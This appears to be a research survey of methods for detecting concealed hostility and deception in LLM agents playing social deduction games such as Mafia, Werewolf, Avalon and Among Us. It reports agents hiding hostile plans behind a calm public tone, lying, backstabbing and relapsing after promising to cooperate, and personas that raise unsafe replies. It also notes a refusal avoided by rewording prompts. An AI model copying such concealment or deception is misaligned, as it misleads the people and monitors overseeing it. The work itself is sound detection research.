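Researchers can estimate how much traces reveal by giving some agents a secret target and counting how often it appears in their reasoning. This rate is probably too high for plans that agents form themselves, because an instruction in the prompt is easy to repeat. Hostile reasoning in a trace is evidence of a plan, but its absence is only weak evidence that the agent had none, so annotators should label a turn without it "no plan recorded" instead of "no plan".

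## Assigning personas and comparing speech with reasoning

When an agent with no assigned persona sends messages that contain no hostility, a researcher can't tell whether it hid any or had none. Assigning a persona helps because the researcher then knows which trait to look for. If the instructions describe a hostile character, hostility should appear in the agent's private reasoning, and the researcher can measure how much of it also appears in the agent's public messages.

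### Writing the persona

Researchers often build personas from two established sets of traits. The Big Five are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and other negative emotions). The Dark Triad consists of Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation for personal gain), narcissism and psychopathy. An anxious persona is high in neuroticism, a hostile one is usually low in agreeableness, and a manipulative one is high in Machiavellianism.

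*AMONGAGENTS* (2024), a text version of Among Us, also used looser personas. An Impostor could be a Strategist, who plans ahead and subtly manipulates others. This description combines a personality with a way of playing, so an agent that manipulates others may only be following a tactical instruction.

*MafiaPersona* uses prompts with three layers, called Trait, Behavior and Game-context. The paper's abstract does not include the prompts' wording, so the example lines below are invented.

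| Layer | Anxious | Hostile | Manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | You worry easily and expect things to go wrong. | You resent other people and enjoy seeing them fail. | You see other people as tools. |
| Behavior | You second-guess your decisions. | You hold grudges and look for ways to get even. | You find out what people want and use it. |
| Game context | When someone accuses you, you assume the vote is lost. | When someone accuses you, you want them out of the game. | When two players disagree, you look for a way to gain from it. |

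None of these lines specifies how the agent should talk. If the prompt instructed an anxious agent to speak hesitantly, its hesitant messages would show only that it follows instructions. So would any gap between a hostile agent's reasoning and its speech if the prompt instructed it to hide its anger.

A persona may need the game-context layer to affect play as well as style. *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (Licato and Steinle, 2025) found that personas improved play only when their traits were translated into explicit rules of thumb.

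Every experiment also needs a neutral persona for comparison, ideally of the same length and format as the others. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models 25 personas: ten that changed a single Big Five trait, ten that combined several, four Dark Triad characters, and one that was moderate in every trait. The models then received harmful requests, and a classifier counted the unsafe replies. These were single exchanges rather than games, but they show that a persona can change more than the trait it names.

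| Persona, given in a system prompt | Unsafe replies, Llama-3.1-8B | Unsafe replies, Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Careless (low conscientiousness) | 41.4% | 42.0% |
| Psychopathic | 27.6% | 53.3% |
| Calm manipulator | 21.3% | 52.3% |

Without a persona, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe replies 3.3% of the time. The careless persona sounds the least sinister of the three, but it produced the most unsafe replies on Llama. A persona may therefore make a model less likely to refuse in general. If a manipulative persona makes an agent deceive more often in Mafia, testing a careless persona too would help show whether the manipulative content was responsible.

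How researchers deliver the persona also matters. When Li, Yang and colleagues added five harmless sample dialogues to the persona description, the average rate of unsafe replies fell from 17.3% to 5.9% on Llama and from 31.6% to 2.8% on Gemma. They also tried activation steering, which leaves the prompt unchanged and adds a direction associated with a trait to the model's internal activations. On Llama, a conscientious, agreeable persona gave unsafe replies 3.8% of the time when prompted and 81.8% when steered, even after the researchers matched how strongly the persona came through on harmless prompts. The reversal also appeared on a DeepSeek reasoning model but not on Gemma, so a result from one delivery method and model may not hold for another.

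### Checking that the persona took hold

An agent that hides its anger perfectly can produce the same public messages as one that ignores its hostile persona. Researchers therefore need to check whether the agent has adopted the persona in a setting where it has no reason to hide it, such as a casual conversation before the game.

One method is to have other models guess the persona. In *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?*, two agents with high or low settings for each Big Five trait discuss a topic, and several judge models infer the settings from the dialogue. A judge guessing at random between high and low would get 20 of 40 dialogues right on average, and 27 or more right about 2% of the time.

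Questionnaires are quicker but easier to fake. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) tests whether seven models change their Dark Triad self-ratings when they have reason to look good or bad in a job application or a legal evaluation. Self-ratings are especially ambiguous for a manipulative persona, because a model playing it convincingly would deny being manipulative.

A third approach is to test how firmly a model holds its persona when challenged. The LessWrong post *personascope measuring how deeply llms adopt personas* describes asking a model to step out of character and say who it is. A model playing Lord Voldemort passes if it still answers as Voldemort. But an agent that admits to being a language model when asked can still play a hostile character consistently for a whole game. In a game, researchers should put such questions to a copy of the agent and repeat the check near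 the end.

### Calculating the gap

To compare speech with reasoning, a researcher scores each passage of private reasoning and the public message that follows it on the same scale, such as 0 to 10 for hostility. The scoring instructions should specify the agent's own attitude, because a sentence like "Iris is furious with me" describes Iris's attitude.

Researchers usually report the effect of a persona as an effect size, d, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread of scores:

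d = (average with the persona − average with the neutral persona) / standard deviation

Suppose three messages from a neutral agent score 2, 3 and 4 for nervousness, and three from an anxious agent score 5, 6 and 7. The averages are 3 and 6, and the standard deviation within each group is 1, so d, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, is 3. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a random message from the anxious agent would score higher than one from the neutral agent about 64% of the time when d is 0.5, and about 90% of the time when d is 1.8.

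The size of d also depends on the unit scored, such as a single message or a whole game. Averaging nine independent messages cuts random variation to a third, which makes d three times as large. Values from two studies are therefore comparable only if both scored the same unit.

The speech-reasoning gap for a trait is d in private reasoning minus d in public speech. The invented scores below are for hostility.

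| | Neutral persona | Hostile persona | Shift | Standard deviation | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Public speech | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The gap is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 standard deviations, or 2.5 points on the original scale. Subtracting the hostile agent's speech score from its reasoning score would give 4.5 points, which is too high because even the neutral agent's reasoning scores 2 points above its speech. Deciding whom to eliminate may sound harsh whatever the agent's persona.

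The gap is positive when the trait shows more in reasoning than in speech, and negative when it shows more in speech, as can happen with impression management. If a persona raises efforts to look calm by 0.4 standard deviations in reasoning and 1.2 in speech, the gap is −0.8.

Reporting the gap in both points and standard deviations is safer. If the public messages were almost equally mild, with a standard deviation of 0.25, the same half-point shift in speech would give a d of 2.0. The standardised gap would then vanish, although the gap in points would still be 2.5. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole games, because messages in the same game influence each other.

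*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's traits separately from its actions, its reasoning and its speech. It measures the mismatch for each trait as σ, the standard deviation of the three scores, which doesn't show which scores are higher. For example, scores of 50 for actions, 80 for reasoning and 20 for speech suggest concealment, while scores of 50, 20 and 80 suggest display, but both sets give a σ of about 24.5. A study of hidden intent should therefore keep the signed difference between the reasoning and speech scores.

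One of their cases shows why scoring several features of speech is also useful. Kimi-K2-Thinking played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.1. In this game, both players do well if they cooperate, but each can gain by betraying the other. Both models knew when the game would end, so neither could retaliate against a betrayal in the last round.

| Kimi's score out of 100 | Rounds 1–3 | Rounds 4–9 | Round 10 |
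|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative behavior | 95 | 93 | 12 |
| Self-interest in reasoning | 34 | 63 | 94 |
| Cooperative tone in speech | 91 | 86 | 61 |
| Strength of commitments in speech | 79 | 55 | 22 |

Before the betrayal, Kimi's tone barely changed, while self-interest in its reasoning nearly doubled. However, its public promises weakened, a warning that a tone score would have mostly missed. Xie and colleagues chose this episode as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the pattern occurs.

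### What MafiaPersona found

*MafiaPersona*, listed for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, compares agents' speech with their reasoning in seven-player Mafia games, where revealing a trait in speech hurts a player's chances of survival. The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and xAI.

The clearest result is that the anxious persona raised nervousness in all five model families, with d values of 4.07, 2.79, 2.63, 2.16 and 1.80, and every 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Even the smallest of these effects is very large, since an anxious agent would score higher than a neutral one in about nine out of ten random comparisons. The agents therefore showed their anxiety in the game despite the penalty, so any concealment was selective.

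This may be because nervousness is harder for a model to keep out of its wording than other traits, or because the prompt described nervous behavior so directly that the agents produced it. Seeing the prompts would help decide between these explanations.

The other main results are easier to interpret next to what chance would produce.

| Result | Reported figure | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
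| Pre-registered predictions that matched the observed effect | 65.7% of 102 | 50%, if each predicted a rise or a fall |
| Persona-trait pairs with the same direction of effect in all five families | 46 pairs | 1 in 16 of the pairs tested |
| Sign agreement in the comparison of speech and reasoning | 84.6% of 13 pairs | 50% |
| Two methods naming the same persona | 26.7% | 20% |

The researchers recorded their predictions before seeing the data, and about 67 of the 102 were right, well above chance (p = 0.002). But a third were wrong, so a persona's label is an unreliable guide to its effects. The 46 consistent pairs are stronger evidence. If the families were independent, the researchers would have had to test more than 700 pairs to expect that many by chance. Nine traits also remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

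The researchers collected 697 reasoning traces to compare speech with reasoning. Some persona signals were present in reasoning but suppressed in speech, while impression management was stronger in speech. An agent that plays down a trait and tries to look trustworthy would produce this combination.

The 84.6% figure is 11 of 13 pairs. If each pair were an independent coin toss, the chance of at least 11 agreeing would be (78 + 13 + 1) / 8,192, or about 1.1%. Pairs that share a persona or come from the same traces are not independent, so the true chance is probably higher. The abstract also doesn't make clear which signs the researchers compared. If the figure counts pairs in which the effects in speech and reasoning had the same sign, then the two channels usually moved in the same direction and differed mainly in strength.

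The 26.7% figure is how often two independent methods named the same persona, compared with 20% by chance. It doesn't measure detection accuracy. If one method were always right, the other would be right 26.7% of the time. If the two were equally accurate and made unrelated errors spread evenly over five personas, each would be right about 43% of the time. They could also share a bias and agree on the wrong answer. Corrected for chance, the agreement is (26.7 − 20) / (100 − 20), or about 8% of the possible improvement over guessing, which is poor. The two methods' results had a rank correlation of 0.52, but the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.79.

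The abstract gives no result for hostility. It doesn't specify whether hostility was among the nine significant traits or which persona signals the agents suppressed. It also omits the number of games, how the researchers scored the text and any comparison with games that had no penalty. *MafiaPersona* therefore supports the general idea that speech and reasoning can diverge under a persona, but it doesn't yet show how much hostility agents hide.

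### Changing the objective instead of the persona

Researchers can also give an agent a secret goal to hide. Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) did this in *Even More Deception*, using eight-player Werewolf and four models, including Qwen 3.5 27B and GPT-5 mini. In each game, they changed the objective of at most one player but not its role. A benevolent player's goal was for its own team to win, an individualistic player's was only to survive, and a malevolent player's was for the opposing team to win. The study used 30 games for each combination of model, role and objective.

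When everyone was benevolent, the village won about 71% of games. A malevolent player on the village side significantly lowered that rate, by 57 percentage points in one case where that player was the seer. An individualistic villager, seer or doctor lowered it by about 14 points on average, although few of the individual comparisons were statistically significant. A doctor who protects only itself can therefore hurt the village without meaning to, which is a reason not to infer hostile intent from a bad outcome.

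The researchers then converted each reasoning trace and public message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped similar texts. The reasoning traces formed separate groups for the three objectives, although benevolent and individualistic werewolves were harder to tell apart. The public messages overlapped heavily across objectives. Fauchard and colleagues conclude that the agents' new strategies remained largely invisible in public.

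The first half of this result partly follows from the experiment's design. Each agent's prompt contained its objective, and published traces include lines such as "My sole objective is survival." Traces that repeat different instructions will form different groups even if the agents plan in the same way. Grouping the traces after removing such sentences would be a better test.

The second half is a little too strong, because simple counts did find differences in the public messages.

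| | Benevolent | Individualistic | Malevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seer's messages that reveal its role | 36% | 20% | 22% |
| Villager's messages that reveal its role | 13% | 11% | 7% |
| Doctor's protections used on itself, Qwen 3.5 27B | 5.7% | 38.0% | 17.1% |
| Doctor's protections used on itself, Gemma 4 31B | 15.3% | 70.3% | 59.7% |

The message counts combine all four models and rely on phrases the researchers picked by hand, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than their size. The counts suggest that an agent with a hidden goal can sound normal while leaving out information it would otherwise share. When the researchers asked the other players twice a day whether anyone was working towards a different goal, they answered "no" more than 90% of the time.

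*Objective Misalignment in LLM-based Multi Agent Social Deception Game*, an ICLR 2026 abstract that appears to describe an earlier version of the study, reports that misaligned agents often achieved their own objectives. In the later results, however, the individualistic agents' chances of survival did not improve significantly.

The traces also show agents controlling their tone. A malevolent doctor planned to propose a vote that "lowers villager count without making me look overtly hostile". A werewolf with its normal objective planned to sow doubt "without being overtly aggressive", and an individualistic one told itself to "Keep tone calm and cooperative". None of these agents had been given a hostile persona. The researchers published the traces as examples of strategies, so they show that agents sometimes deliberately suppress hostility, but not how often. Any study that records reasoning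 could easily count how often agents mention their own tone.

### Three explanations for mild speech

An agent with a hostile persona may speak mildly because it is hiding its hostility for strategic reasons. The persona may also have faded during the game, or the model's safety training may prevent it from playing the part.

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, studied how personas fade in seven models that played eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. They generated dialogues of more than 100 rounds, cut each one off at ten points, and asked the model the same test questions after each cut, so they could link any change in the answers to the conversation up to that point.

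As the dialogues went on, the models drifted from their personas towards their default behaviour, even though the persona description stayed in the system prompt throughout. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished a persona from the default model had fallen by 41%. Larger models also drifted, but less.

Personas faded faster when users gave the model tasks than when they asked the character about itself. Mafia is closer to a task conversation, because agents have to vote and answer arguments. Most games are much shorter than 100 rounds, but Kao and colleagues' GPT-4o games ran to hundreds of messages. Fading is therefore a more plausible explanation for mild speech in long games, and it shouldn't explain mild speech on the first day.

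Fading should weaken the trait in both reasoning and speech. But a study that collects the two in separate calls could create a false gap between them if it restates the persona in the reasoning call and leaves it at the top of a long history in the speech call. The persona should appear in the same place in both prompts. Repeating it near the end of every prompt would also show whether fading matters.

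Safety training is harder to rule out. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had models play 800 fictional characters at four moral levels and used other models to score how well the role-playing models stayed in character.

| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragon | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoist | 2.71 |
| Villain | 2.62 |

Most of the drop came between flawed characters and egoists, so the models had trouble with selfishness even without malice. They did especially badly with deceitful and manipulative characters, and often replaced subtle manipulation with open aggression. In one scene between two cunning rulers, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match instead of a battle of wits. Safety training could therefore make a manipulative agent sound more hostile, though it is supposed to explain why agents speak mildly.

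Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, partly because some models known for strong safety training did poorly. They did not compare the same model before and after that training, so other differences between models could be responsible. A model that plays a villain badly in a story may also still be able to manipulate other players to win a game. The heiress in Patel's Blood on the Clocktower game manipulated other players without being told to play a villain.

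Safety training could still produce hostile reasoning and mild speech without the model having any strategy to hide its intent. If developers mainly reward and penalise what a model says to users, the training may affect its public messages more than its private reasoning, and the resulting gap would look the same as concealment.

| Explanation | Trait in reasoning | Trait in speech | Effect of removing the penalty for being noticed |
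|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic suppression | Stays strong | Weak | Speech shows more of the trait |
| Fading persona | Weakens as the game goes on | Weakens as the game goes on | Little change |
| Safety training | Strong or weak | Mild, or crudely aggressive | Little change |

### Running the game without the penalty

The last column of the table suggests the most useful control, which is to run the same persona with and without a penalty for being noticed. The neutral persona has to play under both conditions too, so the experiment needs four groups of games. All agents may become blunter without a penalty, and that change shouldn't count as hidden hostility.

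In a game like *MafiaPersona*'s, researchers could switch off the rule that penalizes revealing speech. In ordinary Mafia, they could tell the agent that a program will rewrite its messages in a neutral tone before anyone reads them, do so, and score the original messages. The agent could still argue and mislead, but its tone could no longer hurt it or its team. Protecting the agent from elimination wouldn't be enough, because an angry agent could still lose the group's trust and hurt its team.

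Here are some invented results for public hostility, continuing the earlier example:

| | Neutral persona | Hostile persona | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, with penalty | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Speech, without penalty | 1.2 | 3.7 | 2.5 |

Removing the penalty raises the shift in speech by 2.0 points. If the shift in reasoning is 3.0 under both conditions, the penalty accounts for 2.0 points of the original 2.5-point gap between reasoning and speech. The remaining 0.5 needs another explanation, such as safety training or a mild default style. If the shift in reasoning also changed, removing the penalty would have altered how the agent played the persona, and we could not divide the gap this way.

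This comparison would need about 71 games in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point effect of the penalty at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes that a game's average hostility score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Replaying saved games from the same point under both conditions should reduce the number of games needed, because the players and earlier events would be identical.

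If removing the penalty changes nothing, strategic suppression is a less likely explanation, but the agent may have ignored the new rule. Researchers can check this by asking a copy of the agent whether an angry message could hurt its chances. The agent might also understand that the penalty is gone but keep its tone mild out of a habit from training. Running the test on versions of the same model with more and less safety training would help identify such a habit, as long as both versions pass the persona check first.

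## Detecting concealment from actions, beliefs, trained classifiers and activations

An agent that leaves a hostile plan out of its written reasoning still has to act on it. It votes, keeps or breaks promises, and tries to change what the other players believe, and its internal activations may differ from those of an honest player. Researchers have looked for signs of deception in all of these. Anyone with the game log can compare an agent's words with its actions or train a classifier on its speech. Measuring beliefs requires questioning the other players during the game, and reading activations requires running a model whose weights are available.

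### Comparing words with actions

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* counts every action that differs from an announcement as a lie. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) also records what the agent announced and what it did instead, which is more useful for finding hostile intent.

In their game, 20 copies of gpt-5-mini each control some industry and an army, and all depend on a shared natural environment. Polluting industry and large armies deplete it, and everyone loses if it runs out. An agent can attack one neighbour per turn. If its army is larger, it wins and takes some of the neighbour's industry. Agents can also tell their neighbours whom they will attack next turn, or that they will attack nobody. The researchers compared about 18,700 of these declarations with what the agent did the next turn.

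| Category | Declaration | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Honest peace | No attack | No attack |
| Honest threat | Attack on A | Attack on A |
| Bluff | Attack on A | No attack |
| Diversion | Attack on A | Attack on B |
| Backstab | No attack | Attack on A |

When the prompt did not mention lying, 44% of declarations were dishonest, compared with 65% when it explicitly allowed lying. Most of the increase came from diversions, which doubled from 17% to 34% of declarations. Backstabs stayed between about 0.4% and 2%, so bluffs made up roughly 26% without permission to lie and 30% with it.

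Scoring messages by tone would misclassify most of these lies. A bluff is an open threat that harms nobody. A backstab is a peaceful message followed by an attack. A diversion may sound hostile, but it gives the real victim no warning. The backstab is closest to what a polite Mafia player does.

The low backstab rate is a little misleading because it is a share of all declarations. If only 10% of declarations promised peace, a backstab rate of 2% would mean that agents broke one in five of those promises. The share of peace promises that agents broke would measure betrayal better.

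The 44% figure also needs a baseline, because a mismatch can occur without intent to mislead. Agents see their neighbours' current armies at the start of each turn, so an agent may call off an attack because its target has grown stronger. An agent with five neighbours that named one at random and then attacked one at random would also be counted as committing a diversion 80% of the time. Recording the agent's private plan when it makes the declaration, as *When Agents Lie* did, would distinguish planned lies from later changes of plan.

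The lie rate also doesn't measure harm. When agents had no record of their neighbours' past honesty, allowing them to lie raised the average survival rate from 26% to 40%, even though the number of attacks also rose. Showing agents that record hardly changed how often they lied overall but made backstabs rarer.

Researchers can also compare words with actions over a longer period, to see whether agents that agree to change actually do. In *Persuaded but Not Aligned* (ICML 2026), researchers gave agents in Among Us deceptive goals, tried to talk them into cooperating, and later observed them under neutral prompts. At the time, 69% of agents said they accepted the moral argument, but only 46% kept cooperating after the persuasion ended. Nearly all the mismatches between words and later actions came from agents that had agreed and then relapsed, so about a third of those that agreed (23 of every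 69) did not follow through.

In a reverse experiment that pushed agents towards worse behavior, their verbal agreement accurately predicted what they did later. An agent's promise to behave better therefore deserves more doubt than its agreement to behave worse.

An agent that relapses may have been pretending, or it may have meant what it wrote and returned to its original goal when nothing in the prompt reminded it of the argument. Repeating the argument in the later prompt, without asking for a response, would help separate these explanations. A control group of agents that never heard the argument would show how much cooperation to expect without it.

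In Mafia and Avalon, players make claims about roles more often than they announce future moves. In *CSP4SDG*, Xu, Meng and colleagues built a program that checks such claims against the public record of human games. A language model first converts the log into constraints. Some constraints are certain and rule out some role assignments. For example, a mission with one fail card must have had at least one evil player on it. Other constraints, such as a player's claim to be good or a vote against a team, only make some of the remaining assignments more likely.

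| Average probability given to each player's true role | Avalon | Mafia |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint program | 34% | 73% |
| Language model reading the chat and public events | 14% | 66% |
| Chance | 27% | 68% |

These figures cover games in which the good players made no false role claims. They give each method's best result from an outside observer's position. The program beat the language model in both games but was only 5 to 7 points above chance. The public record of a real game often leaves many role assignments possible.

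Comparing an agent's words with its actions takes little work and is easy to check, since it needs only a log and a rule for extracting claims. But it misses an agent that does exactly what it says for a reason it hides. For example, the heiress in Patel's Blood on the Clocktower game wanted both executions she called for, so comparing her words with her votes would have revealed no dishonesty.

### Training classifiers on tactics

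Public speech may still contain evidence of such a plan, even if its tone doesn't. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to consider why a player might make a particular statement. Their work is the strongest evidence so far that public text can reveal more than its tone does, though this evidence depends on how the researchers made the text.

Their corpus contains 5,000 utterances from 250 games of a simplified Avalon with three good players, two evil ones and no special roles. One good player, the Investigator, speaks last in each round and names suspects. The other players' 4,000 utterances each carry one of 37 tactic labels. A label describes how the utterance relates to the truth and what social goal it serves, as in these examples:

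| Relation to the truth | A tactic for good players | A tactic for evil players |
|---|---|---|
| Open and factual | Sharing evidence | Giving accurate details that distract from the relevant truth |
| Selective | Stating probabilities to stay flexible | Cherry-picking favourable evidence |
| Careless | Over-explaining | Talking purely for effect |
| False | Making an honest mistake | Asserting the opposite of a known truth |

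Each row pairs tactics that could sound alike but differ in purpose.

A program assigned the roles, teams, votes and mission results for the corpus. Language models then wrote a line for each speaker to fit an assigned tactic and skill level. Another model, which was not given the roles, wrote the Investigator's reasoning, including a suspicion level for each player and a guess at what the strongest suspects wanted others to believe.

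Saad and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 225 of the games. They first trained it to imitate the Investigator's reasoning, then rewarded it for results such as naming the right players. They tested it on the remaining 25 games and counted how often it named both evil players and nobody else.

| Reader | Games solved out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Best trained detector | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
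| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B without training | 6 or 12, depending on the prompt |
| Two names at random | about 4 |

A score of 18 out of 25 games has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 86%, so the order of the top readers is uncertain. The best detector was also the best of eight training runs. Three training runs of a similar setup without tactic labels solved 64% of games on average.

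These readers saw the votes, teams and mission results as well as the dialogue. The mission results alone rule out some pairs of players, and choosing at random among the remaining pairs would solve about 81 of the 250 games, or 32%. In the corpus, the Investigator solved 233, or 93%. Saad and colleagues attribute the difference to the dialogue, but some of it may come from the votes and teams, which a program generated using rules that depended on the players' roles. Running the detector again without the dialogue would show how much the dialogue contributed.

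The 93% figure could also be too high because the judge model that selected the Investigator's reasoning knew the roles. The researchers generated two versions of the reasoning for each round, and the judge kept one. When both versions passed every check, which happened 79% of the time, the judge chose the one closer to the truth. This probably had little effect, because two people who did not know the roles made almost the same choices on a sample.

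The artificial dialogue is a bigger concern. About 86% of the tactic-labelled lines used a tactic available to only one side, and the model writing each line knew the speaker's role and which tactic to use. A detector may therefore learn how GPT-5.2, which wrote most of the lines, writes when asked to cherry-pick evidence. An agent playing to win instead chooses its own tactics and has a reason to sound like an honest player.

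A test on 20 games between human players suggests that much of the skill does not carry over. These games had six players and included special roles. Across all 82 rounds, F1 rose from 0.43–0.46 before training to 0.53–0.60 after it. This looks like a clear gain until we compare it with a detector that always accuses everyone. Two of the Investigator's five fellow players are evil, so that detector would have a precision of 2/5 and a recall of 1, and its F1 would be:

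2 × 0.4 × 1 / (0.4 + 1) = 0.57

The trained detectors did about as well as this rule. The model named only 1.2 to 1.6 suspects per round before training, which kept its recall low, and 2.1 to 3.1 after. Its precision was 49% or 63% before training, depending on the prompt, and 45% to 58% after. Most of the improvement therefore came from naming more suspects. By the end of the game, the trained detectors identified exactly the right pair 20% to 47% of the time, compared with 20% or 40% without training and 10% by chance.

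Training a detector took only 25 to 35 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Producing labelled games takes more effort, and researchers would need to repeat it for each new game. They should also check for refusals when they use a commercial model as a reader. Claude Opus 5.5 at first refused to continue in 16 of the 25 games, because the provider's system treated the request for a "reasoning trace" as an attempt to extract its reasoning. It answered every round after the researchers replaced such phrases with words like "report". Without that change, the refusals would have looked like a failure to spot deception.

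### Measuring changes in other players' beliefs

A classifier shows whether a reader can spot a deceiver, but to measure whether the deceiver misled anyone, researchers have to find out what the other players believed before and after it spoke. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) does this in AmongUs-X, a benchmark of 8,718 games of Among Us played by 21 models from seven families.

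Like MafiaScope, AmongUs-X privately asks agents for their beliefs. Each agent estimates how likely each other player is to be an Impostor, once before a meeting's discussion and again just before the vote. It also gives its voting intentions. Eight measures combine these answers with the game log.

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Detection accuracy | How close an agent's beliefs are to the true roles |
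| Deceptive efficacy | How far crewmates' suspicion of an Impostor falls during a meeting |
| Social influence | How much the other players' voting intentions change |
| Belief volatility | How much an agent changes its own beliefs |
| Consensus within a side | Whether teammates agree on whom to vote out |
| Alibi grounding | How well the rooms an agent mentions match the rooms it visited |
| Zero-shot coordination | Whether teammates spread out and support each other's accounts without a private channel |
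| Objective and viability | Whether an agent makes progress on its goal and also survives |

Deceptive efficacy is the most direct measure of successful deception. For an Impostor i, it is:

ΔSᵢ = average over crewmates j of (bⱼ before − bⱼ after)

Here bⱼ is the probability crewmate j gives that i is an Impostor. In this invented example, Rosa is the Impostor:

| Crewmate | Suspicion of Rosa before | After | Fall in suspicion |
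|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Ben | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Cal | 0.40 | 0.55 | −0.15 |

Suspicion of Rosa fell slightly during the meeting, by an average of (0.10 + 0.20 − 0.15) / 3 = 0.05, even though Cal now suspects her more.

When each model played against copies of itself, the average was negative for all 21 models, ranging from −0.167 to −0.005. Impostors were usually suspected more after meetings than before, yet every model won some games as the Impostor. Mirakhor concludes that they won by killing efficiently and surviving, without deceiving anyone.

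Mirakhor also used games between different models to test whether ratings based on wins and losses reflect the skills each role needs. The table shows correlations across 20 models for three common rating methods.

| Rating | Crew rating and detection | Impostor rating and deceptive efficacy | Impostor rating and the objective-viability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
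| TrueSkill | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

Win rate is a poor substitute for measuring deception because the number of Impostors alone can change it greatly. With four crewmates, the crew won 94% of self-play games against one Impostor and 46% against two. The correlations are also imprecise. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.22 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.25 to 0.60. The stronger correlation with the objective-viability score is partly built in, since that score counts kills and Impostors win by killing.

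The claim that Impostors never deceived anyone is too strong. For the model with an average of −0.005, individual results had a standard deviation of 0.150. If these were normally distributed, suspicion of the Impostor fell in nearly half of the meetings.

The negative averages may also result more from how meetings work than from what Impostors say. A meeting often starts because somebody has found a body, and honest players then share evidence. Suppose this evidence alone would have raised the average suspicion of Rosa from 0.40 to 0.70, but her defence held it at 0.50. Her score is −0.10, even though her speech reduced suspicion by 0.20 compared with saying nothing. To measure her effect, researchers could rerun the meeting with a neutral line in place of her messages and compare the crewmates' final beliefs. The social-influence score needs the same control, because it attributes every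 change in the other players' intentions to each speaker, whoever caused it.

AmongUs-X also makes lying unusually difficult, because its software checks statements about locations against the log and can insert "LIE DETECTED" into the listeners' prompts. The software gives Impostors a menu of prepared lies and rejects messages in which they incriminate themselves. These features standardise play, but the results don't measure how well the same models would invent lies or how often unaided listeners would believe them.

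The alibi score can rate a killer who withholds the location of a murder above an honest crewmate who gives a short, true answer. It divides the number of rooms that an agent both visited and mentioned by the number it visited or mentioned. If Rosa visited Admin, Storage and Electrical, killed somebody in Electrical, and mentions only Admin and Storage, she scores 2/3. An honest crewmate who visited four rooms and mentions only one of them scores 1/4.

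A belief measure is useful only if it reflects what the agents think and do. In the games between different models, the agents' stated probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that players given a 70% chance of being an Impostor were Impostors about 70% of the time. This is only weak evidence that the beliefs were informative, because a predictor that gave every player the same probability would have been almost as well calibrated.

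Beliefs calculated by a program cannot safely replace asking the agents what they believe. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had software estimate each player's role in nine-player Werewolf and showed the agents the estimates. The good side's win rate rose from 20.5% to 39%, yet the agents' actions matched the estimates only about 21% of the time. Giving the estimates only to the werewolves helped the good side more than giving them only to the good side, and Gao and colleagues do not determine why. By contrast, agents in MafiaScope's games usually voted for the suspect they themselves had just named.

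### Reading a model's activations

At each layer, a language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. A linear probe gives each number a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The h values are activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b so that deceptive text scores high and honest text scores low. Probes are appealing because they might detect a lie that an agent never mentions in its reasoning.

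In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a text version of the game to study deception that follows from an agent's objectives. The prompts explain the rules and the agent's goal without telling it to lie. According to their LessWrong post, also called *Among Us*, they trained probes on factual questions that began with an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest model, and the probes generalised very well to the game, which was not in their training data. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) had also reported that probes trained on simple examples of honesty and dishonesty could transfer surprisingly well. If such transfer is reliable, researchers can train a probe without labelling any games.

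Later tests have had mixed results. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes probes for falsification, withholding and equivocation in agents that use software tools. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979, meaning it ranked a random deceptive case above a random honest one about 98% of the time. But it missed many deceptive runs at thresholds that kept false alarms low. When 2% of neutral turns triggered it, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. A combined detector for all three forms caught 35.9% at the 2% setting.

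If one flagged turn is enough to accuse an agent, and false alarms are independent, a 2% false-alarm rate per turn gives an honest agent a 33% chance of being accused over 20 turns (1 − 0.98²⁰). Researchers should therefore report false alarms per game as well as per turn.

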